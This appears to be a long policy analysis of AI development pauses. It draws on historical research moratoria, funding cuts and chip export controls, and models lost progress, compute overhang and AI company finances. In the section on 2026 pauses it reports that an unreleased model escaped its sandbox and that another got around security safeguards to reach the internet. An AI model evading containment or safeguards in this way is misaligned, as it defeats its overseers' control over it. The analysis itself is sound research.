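In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that its vague wording could make it either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

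NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires the suspended projects to wait until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The guidance was due by mid-November 2026, though another passage allows until mid-January 2027. Even if agencies met the earlier deadline, the projects waited about a year and a half before the new body could consider them.

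### Effects on output and careers

Shea warned in 2014 that the pause might delay results, push researchers out of the field and move the work to countries with looser rules. No one appears to have causally estimated any of these effects.

*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a Georgetown University study by Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), is the broadest count of the research. It found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that reported making pathogens stronger or weaker, and researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half. The full set averages roughly 300 papers a year, most of them on work the pause did not affect, so the loss of 18 projects would be very hard to detect in the count.

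The Georgetown study is more useful on the danger of a broad rule. Scientists use the same procedures to strengthen and weaken pathogens, and often can't predict which result they will get. About a quarter of the papers were about vaccine development. Restricting the whole category would therefore stop much fairly safe and useful work.

Furman and colleagues studied stem cell research by comparing American papers with foreign ones, but that method would be difficult to apply here. The American health department had funded both of the original bird flu studies, including Fouchier's in the Netherlands, so the pause could also affect foreign laboratories. Even without that problem, there were too few American projects for a reliable estimate.

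### What earlier security rules cost

Better numbers exist for an earlier set of American rules, which regulated dangerous pathogens without stopping the work. After someone mailed anthrax spores to several people in 2001, killing five, Congress passed two laws that required background checks, registration and secure laboratories for research on listed pathogens. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their results:

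| Papers per million dollars of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

The number of papers on the two regulated pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, rose markedly because funding rose even faster. Dias and colleagues conclude that the cost of a paper rose two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive. After adjusting for that increase, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

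Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Large, sudden funding increases are also hard to spend well, as the doubling of the NIH budget suggested, and *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase. Morse's objections are good, though he is not neutral: he worked at the CDC, which helps enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee behind their first version.

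The effects on researchers were mixed. At least two prominent scientists publicly gave up work on the listed pathogens. New scientists entered the field after the laws passed, but many did not stay. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules were affecting their collaborations. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Yet in a later survey, 93 percent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Scientists seem to accept security rules more readily than the complaints about paperwork suggest.

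### Agreeing on how to resume

The most successful scientific moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. Genentech, founded in 1976, helped to produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the drug went on sale in the early 1980s. The guidelines have lasted, with revisions, for nearly fifty years, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them. Such a promising field would probably have grown quickly without a moratorium, so its growth shows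 only that a short pause need not do lasting harm. Its scientists also agreed that precautions could make most experiments acceptable, whereas some critics of the bird flu experiments think nobody should do them.

AI companies and their critics are further apart than the scientists at Asilomar were, so an AI pause could easily overrun as the virus pauses did. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end only once a new regulator was ready. The 2014 pause could also end only once the government adopted a policy, and it lasted over three years even though the advisory board already existed, the 2013 rule offered a model and only a few laboratories were affected. An AI pause would cost companies far more, so they would press much harder for it to end. That pressure could lead the regulator to work faster or to settle for weak rules.

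A fixed waiting period, like the one Amodei proposes, can end without anyone finishing a policy. But the flu researchers also chose a fixed period, and they extended it because the dispute was still unsettled after 60 days. Amodei's version would also let an agency extend the wait, so its length would depend on what the agency needed to know and how long the tests took.

AI regulators would also have to decide what a pause covers. Some virologists objected to rules based on an experiment's likely result, because they do the experiment to find out the result. AI developers similarly struggle to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A cap on training compute would avoid this problem, because a company can calculate a run's compute in advance. But like the 2014 list of three viruses, a cap would miss dangerous work outside the chosen category.

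## How much progress is lost, and how much is caught up

A one-year pause in AI development might set the field back by less than a year, because some work would continue during the pause and companies would make up some of the rest afterward. The seven cases give a rough idea of how much a field loses and recovers, although in most of them nobody has measured the whole field's output.

### The seven cases compared

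| Case | What funders withdrew | How long | Fall in output | Rebound | Evidence on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters | Much of the government money for basic AI research | About 6 years, then about 10 | Not measured | Boom in the 1980s; neural networks only in 2012 | Weak |
| Super Collider | One accelerator | Permanently | Higgs boson found perhaps 2–5 years late | CERN found it instead | Weak |
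| NIH budget | 11% of purchasing power by 2007; 2,291 grants in 2025 | Over a decade; months or more | 7% fewer papers after missing one grant; total unknown | Budget almost back, success rate not | Strong for one grant, weak for the field |
| Late grants and shrinking programs | Up to half of a program's money | Months to 3 years | 15% fewer papers per researcher | Programs recovered, their researchers only partly | Fairly strong |
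| Soviet science | Four-fifths of federal spending on civilian research | The 1990s | Not measured; staff fell 55% | Less than half its old size in 2003 | Strong for small grants, weak for the collapse |
| Stem cell limits | Federal money for work on new cell lines | 7.5 years | 35–40% below the expected level (disputed) | Began in 2004, during the limits | Moderate |
| Virus pauses | Federal money for about 18 projects | 38 months | Not measured | Unknown | Almost none |

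The most complete figures come from the shrinking federal programs. The average program's budget halved, but researchers replaced some of the lost money, so their total funding fell by 14 percent. Papers per researcher fell by about as much, 15 percent, so there is little sign that researchers learned to do the same work with less.

If a pause applied to every AI company, nobody could replace the forbidden work in this way. Soviet scientists were closest to that position because they had almost no other funder, and even a small grant made a large difference to their output.

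Recovery depended mainly on whether someone continued the work. Private donors supported American stem cell research while the federal limits lasted, and IBM and other companies continued speech recognition research after DARPA dropped it. Neural network research lost its funding and its place in the textbooks, and it took much longer to recover. The Super Collider is an exception to this pattern of partial losses, because a fifth of a tunnel can't be used for physics experiments.

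No field in the seven cases jumped back to its old path when support returned. The American share of stem cell papers was about the same in 2011 as it had been under Bush's limits, and Russian science was still short of mid-career researchers years after its budget stopped falling. The closest example of a jump was the success of neural networks in 2012, which relied on chips that others had developed for video games while few researchers were working on neural networks. Opponents of an AI pause fear a similar jump, but faster and on a larger scale.

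### The compute overhang

They argue that chips would continue to improve and accumulate during a pause in training, so the first model after the pause could use far more compute than the last one before it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose put numbers on this. Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave hardware research alone, because chips have so many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and companies could use all of the gain as soon as the pause ended.

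Belrose worries about a sudden jump because safety research depends on trial and error. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find and correct faults, and use the older model to help check the new one. After a large jump they would have much less time to do this, and the models they had tested would be a poor guide to the new one. Lifting the pause gradually would shrink the overhang, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage an orderly phase-out. Even if they did, the compute available to companies would grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause.

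These figures are much less alarming for a short pause. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, a dollar buys only 32 percent more computing power after one year. Most of the extra compute would come from buying more chips, which depends on whether companies still want them.

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of cost and performance for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress sped up once the obstacle was gone. He found no good example.

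Land speed records came closest to catching up. They rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Progress was very fast for the next two years, but the record did not quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

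Other graphs showed the pattern expected from a pause followed by catch-up, but nobody had stopped work on the technologies they tracked. Optical cable capacity stalled because one generation of cable needed three design changes at once, and then it caught up. Particle accelerators improved in bursts, each of which came from a new design.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because when a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and the restricted industry is weaker. A ban also discourages investors and students. Money might return quickly when the ban ended, but people who had chosen other careers would not. Demand for a technology's inputs also falls when a ban stops one of their main buyers. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so stopping them had no effect on engine design. But AI companies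 are among the largest buyers of graphics chips, and chip makers would probably invest less without them.

The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of those technologies can have faced an outside obstacle that was later removed. It probably had only a handful of real chances to find an overhang. The virus pauses support Heninger's point about bans that last longer than planned. His point about demand applies less to the milder pauses proposed in 2026, which would let companies buy chips to serve customers and use them for training later.

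Some opponents of a pause expect the reverse of an overhang. In the pseudonymous essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that most short-term progress in AI comes from investment, which depends on momentum that a pause would break. The field would then enter another winter, with only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. This argument and Belrose's can't both hold for the same pause. If investors leave, there are few idle chips and no sudden jump, but far more progress is lost than the pause's length suggests. If they stay, the delay is shorter and the jump larger.

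### An illustrative one-year halt

A simple calculation shows how the delay and the jump are related. Suppose a company's progress depends on its effective compute, the computing power of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 6 each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the company's own stock of chips grows at the same rate, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 6 × 2.5 = 15 in a normal year.

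Suppose a government halts training for 12 months. The company continues to buy chips and uses all of them for training as soon as the halt ends. Some research on methods also continues, achieving a share *a* of normal algorithmic progress. If *a* is one half, methods still improve by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

Growth that multiplies is easier to handle as logarithms, which add. In a normal year, the company gains ln 6 + ln 2.5 = 1.79 + 0.92 = 2.71. The halt costs it (1 − *a*) × 1.79. Dividing the loss by a normal year's gain gives the lasting delay as a fraction of a year, so in months it is

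12 × (1 − a) × ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 2.5).

| Share of algorithmic progress that continues | Lasting delay | Jump in effective compute at the end | Lasting delay if chip purchases also stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 8 months | 2.5-fold (4 months' progress) | 12 months |
| Half (a = ½) | 4 months | 6-fold (8 months' progress) | 8 months |
| All (a = 1) | None | 15-fold (12 months' progress) | 4 months |

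The delay and the jump always add up to 12 months, because any progress the halt does not prevent arrives when the halt ends. To get a long delay without a jump, a government would have to stop both research on methods and the purchase of chips, or limit how quickly companies could use what they had saved up. Li Gan's model of a halt, in which every milestone comes a year late, assumes that the laboratory resumes progress at its old speed and uses the extra compute for something else. A company with rivals would probably not do that unless a rule required it.

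The sixfold figure is uncertain. Scher and colleagues used threefold, which would reduce the longest delay from 8 months to 6.5. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year, which would give a delay of 5 months. But the experiment covered only public methods and the first stage of training.

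Growth may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In OpenAI's data, it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, but it makes a constant growth rate look doubtful.

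Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which supports the idea that methods matter more than chips. In the example, algorithmic progress accounts for two-thirds of normal growth. A halt that stopped this research would therefore set progress back much more than one that only prevented the largest training runs.

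### How much research would continue

The value of *a* depends on what the halt forbids. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of even the strict 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. So researchers could do a lot of work on data without breaking a ban on large runs. Bush's stem cell limits had a similar effect, since American scientists published a growing share of the research they could still do with the old cell lines.

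But some improvements only appear at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each input. The design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times more efficient. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably overlook such a method, or discover its value only after the halt. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap on research compute would reduce *a* much more than a ban on a few large runs would.

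Ideas could also pile up unused, as chips do. Anna Wang argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang". Her proposed waiting period would therefore let developers keep training a model while they test it, and bar them only from using it for other work inside the company.

If AI does much of the research, the example needs two changes that have opposite effects. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according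 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The first change is that a halt would lose more progress. Without a halt, each new model would speed up research on the next, so progress would accelerate. During a halt, researchers would have only the last model to work with and would fall further behind that accelerating path each month.

The other change makes a halt less effective. Chips that no longer train models could run many more copies of the existing model as researchers. If that model were good enough, algorithmic progress could be faster during the halt than without it. In the formula, *a* would be greater than one and the delay would be negative, so the company would end the halt further ahead than if it had never stopped training. Nobody knows whether current models are good enough for that, but the possibility is a strong reason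 to doubt that a halt covering only training would work. Lifland proposes pausing research as well.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lotz reports that in September an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

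Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Research continues during the delay, subject to the company's 14-day waiting period.

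A commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a new generation and was moving its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心, gives this some support. It reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November one is far more capable than any model Anthropic has released. The company therefore had plenty to work on while it waited. The delay could still be real, since the next pretraining run might otherwise have begun in November, but having these models probably reduced the progress lost.

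Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these pauses slowed progress. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. On the example's assumptions, about a week of progress would have been lost even if all research on methods had stopped. An interruption that short would not show up in OpenAI's loss figures, which cover 13 models over four years. The loss fell unusually fast in 2026 despite both pauses, but nobody knows how fast it would have fallen without them.

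### Why the modeled delays differ

In the absence of measurements, the best estimates come from models of how fast AI will improve. Two groups have published estimates for Anthropic's steps and for the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
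| 14-day wait, throughout | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, throughout | Lifland | AI does nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait, throughout | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait, throughout | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait, throughout | Lifland | AI does nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
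| 60-day wait, throughout | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A six-week delay sets progress back by less than three days, while a two-week wait sets it back by more than five weeks, mostly because the delay and the wait are different kinds of measure. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay happens once and affects one stage of one model's training, while research and later training continue. The formula from the example gives a loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 if about 90 percent of normal algorithmic progress continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the loss from this delay.

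The underestimate might be larger than that. If pretraining has become a bigger source of progress, as OpenAI's falling loss suggests, delaying it should set progress back more than it used to. But Anthropic can use the six weeks to improve its methods, so the run that begins in January should be better than one begun in November.

A waiting period applies to every new model, so researchers must always use an older model than the best one they have, and the effect builds up. It does not build up very quickly because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind (Gould and Bostock 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

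How far a rule sets AI development back depends on how fast models are improving. A two-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest one when progress is slow, but much worse when it is fast. The same rule therefore causes a longer delay the further AI development has gone. This probably explains why the estimates rise from one milestone to the next, and why Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days, measured to the most distant milestone, is longer than Lifland's four weeks.

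The choice of milestone also affects how the results sound. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote of the 14-day wait that "the inadequacy of this offer very nearly makes me speechless". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, according to Gould and Bostock. None of the estimates comes near that.

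Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two groups is not independent confirmation. The model also includes the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI system. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are based on the rule starting in January 2027.

Changing one assumption can shift the forecast more than any of the pauses. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, which researchers can check quickly. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is harder to check and so harder to train an AI to do. If AI improves equally fast at both, it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 in the adapted model. If it improves at the second kind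 only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is four times the longest delay in the table.

Estimates of a pause's effect are more reliable than the forecast dates, because an error in the forecasting model affects both the path with the pause and the path without it. Such an error can still distort the estimates, though. For example, if AI contributes little to research for the next two years, a rule against using the newest models for research will delay progress very little.

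### Chip export controls as a compute cap

No government has capped the compute of its own AI companies. The closest case is the American restrictions on selling the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, which began in October 2022 and have been revised several times. Chinese companies have been free to do any research they like, but with much less compute than their American rivals.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Amodei, who supports the export controls, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would take about six months to catch up, which is at the low end of that range. Parrack put the American lead in compute at ninefold.

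These figures fit the growth rates in the example surprisingly well. If Chinese companies had methods as good as the American ones and a ninth of the compute, they would be 12 × ln 9 ÷ ln 15, or about 10 months, behind. The lag would stay at 10 months as long as the ratio stayed at nine. The match is partly luck, because Parrack's ratio compares countries, while training a model depends on how much compute one company can gather in one place, and Chinese methods may be better or worse than American ones.

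The controls can't account for the whole lag, since American companies also spend far more on chips. As a hypothetical example, if the American lead in compute had been threefold without the controls, the lag would have been about 5 months, and four years of controls would have added the other 5. Nobody can observe what the lead would have been, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Followers can also catch up by reading published research, copying designs and training their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an online essay, estimates that the compute needed to reach a capability level that someone else has already achieved falls much faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, by 16- to 26-fold a year for some levels. One objection in the essay's discussion is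 that its method exaggerates the rate. If every country were under the same cap, there would be no leader to copy, and progress would probably slow more than it has in China.

The commenter RogerDearnaley thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder, but gives no data. If this is right, the Chinese lag was short partly because Chinese companies could learn from American models, and chip controls would have worked better alongside controls on copying.

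A ceiling on the size of training runs would work differently from a fixed ratio. If runs could not grow but methods still improved sixfold a year, progress would continue at about two-thirds of its normal speed, a loss of about four months of progress for each year under the ceiling. Chips would accumulate in the meantime, so lifting the ceiling suddenly could recover most of the lost progress at once.

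The ceiling would also have to be low enough to restrict what developers train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, saying that many took far less. A ceiling of 10^26, which is within the range of existing proposals, would have allowed most of those models. The 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would be much stricter.

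## Where researchers and research go

In five of the seven cases, researchers lost the money that paid them, and many left their laboratory or their field. In the other two, the stem cell limits and the virus pauses, most researchers seem to have kept their jobs but could no longer use federal money for certain experiments. American chip controls, by contrast, took equipment away from Chinese companies but left their researchers free to keep working.

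| Case | What researchers lost | Where the people went | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters | Pay, at a few laboratories | Companies and nearby subjects; most professors stayed | IBM, other companies, more universities |
| Super Collider | Pay | About half of 190 physicists left the field, by one estimate | CERN |
| NIH budget | Pay, mostly for junior staff | Few counts | Mostly unknown |
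| Late grants and shrinking programs | Pay | Out of universities; many trainees apparently abroad | Partly to private funders |
| Soviet science | Nearly all the value of their pay | About ten left science for each one who emigrated | Partly to the countries that took the emigrants |
| Stem cell limits | Federal money for newer cell lines | Nobody counted | Donors, states and foreign laboratories |
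| Virus pauses | Federal money for certain experiments | Nobody counted | Unknown |

People left quickly when their pay was in doubt. The Texas laboratory lost all its doctoral physicists within twenty months, and Russia's research staff shrank by a fifth between 1990 and 1992. Very few are on record as returning. James and Janet Baker resumed DARPA-funded work on speech recognition in 1986, but as the owners of a company.

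Research often moved abroad without the researchers. American physicists used CERN's collider from their home universities, and China and Britain made a growing share of new stem cell lines, though there is no evidence that American scientists moved there.

Losing permission to do research probably harms careers less than losing pay, but the two cases are weak evidence for this because both were small. A virologist who could not do one bird flu experiment could study another virus. The rules also let scientists do the research with other funding, which a binding AI pause would not allow.

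### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The best evidence on whether researchers or equipment matter more comes from Nazi Germany. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) studies science departments at German and Austrian universities. Some lost scientists to Nazi dismissals, and some lost buildings to Allied bombs.

In April 1933 a new German law removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts, including 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and almost 19 percent of mathematicians. Losses ranged from nobody in some departments to 60 percent of professors in others. A summary on the Progress Forum website, also titled *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, reports that the number of committed Nazis in a department did not predict its losses. This makes it less likely that existing differences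 between departments explain the later decline of the worst-hit ones.

The bombing was close to random. British crews flew mostly at night and aimed at whole cities, and only about a fifth of them got within five miles of their destination. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 1941 also hit 25 other cities. The quality of a chemistry department's research therefore had little to do with whether its building was destroyed.

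The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely output varied:

| | Dismissal of scientists | Bombing of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of a 10% loss | Output fell by 0.2 standard deviations | Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations |
| Long-run effect | Output still lower in 1980 | No lasting fall; output was rising by 1970 |
| Papers lost in top journals | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

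By these totals, the dismissals did about nine times as much damage as the bombs, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the dismissals had eleven more years to do harm. The dismissed scientists were also much better than average. The 15 percent of physicists who lost their posts had received 64 percent of the citations to physics papers published before 1933, so a department that lost a tenth of its people often lost far more than a tenth of its talent. Losing one scientist in the top 5 percent lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run.

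Departments declined because, after losing their best scientists, they could no longer recruit the best young ones, which explains why the damage was so large and lasted for decades. The scientists who remained did not publish less. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 papers in top journals over the period, only about an eighth of the number their old departments lost.

Much of that loss was a gain elsewhere. Princeton University and the Institute for Advanced Study hired many of the exiles, including Albert Einstein, and ambitious American students stopped going to Germany to learn physics. The study measures departments' output, so it doesn't show how much science the world lost.

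### How idle chips differ from bombed laboratories

If AI companies stopped training models but kept paying their researchers, the loss would look more like the bombing than the dismissals. The teams would stay together and could still attract recruits. When the halt ended, they would probably have better equipment than before, as the bombed departments may have had after postwar reconstruction.

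The most obvious limit of the comparison is the cost of equipment. After a raid severely damaged the University of Cologne's chemistry institute, the claim for damages was about $300,000 in 2011 prices. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. A chemist in the 1940s could do a good deal with borrowed glassware, but training a frontier model takes far more computing power than borrowed laptops can provide.

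Modern evidence also suggests that equipment matters more. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment had a substantial and lasting drop in output. Chips left idle by an AI pause would still be intact, though, and a company could switch them back on.

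Unlike the bombing of a building, a halt to computing could also stop AI agents that do research. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. If the two were equivalent, which is doubtful, agents would be doing about three-quarters of the work. A halt that idled the chips they ran on would resemble a mass dismissal while it lasted, but the company could bring all of them back on the first day after it ended.

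An AI engineer at a paused company could take a job with a foreign rival within weeks if the rival were still training models, whereas a German physicist whose laboratory burned down in 1944 could hardly do so.

These differences suggest that a halt, while it lasted, would reduce output much more than the bombs did, which is what its supporters want. They are weaker evidence about output in the years afterward, which would depend mainly on whether the researchers had stayed.

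### Who would keep paying

Anthropic's finances, which it had to disclose before selling shares to the public in November 2026, give some idea of how long a company could afford this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Even if its research computing had sat idle for those six months, Anthropic could have paid the full $9.7 billion for it and had about $4 billion left for wages and everything else, provided its customers stayed.

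Anthropic's bills are about to grow much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, of which about $17 billion came in the third quarter. If sales stayed at that level, they would bring in $68 billion a year, almost enough to cover that year's obligations. The company's share sale raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and that money could pay the wages.

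Anthropic could not afford a longer freeze. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030. About $381 billion of that would fall in the 39 months after September 2027, which is $117 billion a year against annual sales of $68 billion. Even with no wages or other costs, the company would use up the money from the share sale in about the spring of 2029.

This rough calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so slower construction would postpone the bills. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve more customers. But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses what they provide.

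The calculation also assumes that customers stay, but most can leave with little or no notice, and they would have good reason to if a rival released a much better model. If every company paused, customers would have no better model to switch to, so a shared pause would cost each company much less than the same pause taken alone. Google and Meta could pay for idle data centers for longer than Anthropic could because they earn most of their money from advertising.

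Impatient shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to end a pause. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a company that Anthropic's founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic must also by law weigh the public benefit against its investors' interests. These protections would not cover what Anthropic owes cloud companies.

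Such a company can pay for a short pause out of savings, but an indefinite one would require growing sales or release from its contracts. Whether the pause is short or indefinite probably matters as much to staff. The late NIH grants suggest that people leave when they doubt the money will come. Many AI engineers own shares in their company, so a pause that investors expected to last would reduce the engineers' wealth even if their salaries continued.

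Anthropic's delay is somewhere in between. It is planned to end in January, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

### Would the researchers stay?

Senior people already move between AI companies often. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts at least 11 executives and project leaders who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. Three of them, who had run OpenAI's Stargate data center project, went to Meta.

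OpenAI had by then scaled back or closed several side projects, including video generation and AI for science, and the heads of both were among those who left. The example is useful because the company stopped certain kinds of work, as a pause would, without being short of money. The report attributes the departures to the change in priorities, though at least one executive left for health reasons. It covers managers and includes little about the ordinary researchers who would make up most of a paused team.

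A pause could also attract people. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them drawn by one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise such practices whether or not they care about them. A company could plausibly attract people by slowing down if it remained at the frontier. A company that stopped for years would have much less to offer an ambitious engineer, and Waldinger's departments declined because of this kind of failure to recruit.

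### Turning researchers toward safety

Supporters of a pause hope that some of the freed researchers would work on safety. The best evidence on the cost of redirecting scientists comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH records to estimate how scientists respond when the agency offers money for a particular topic. Getting them to work on even slightly different topics took substantial funding.

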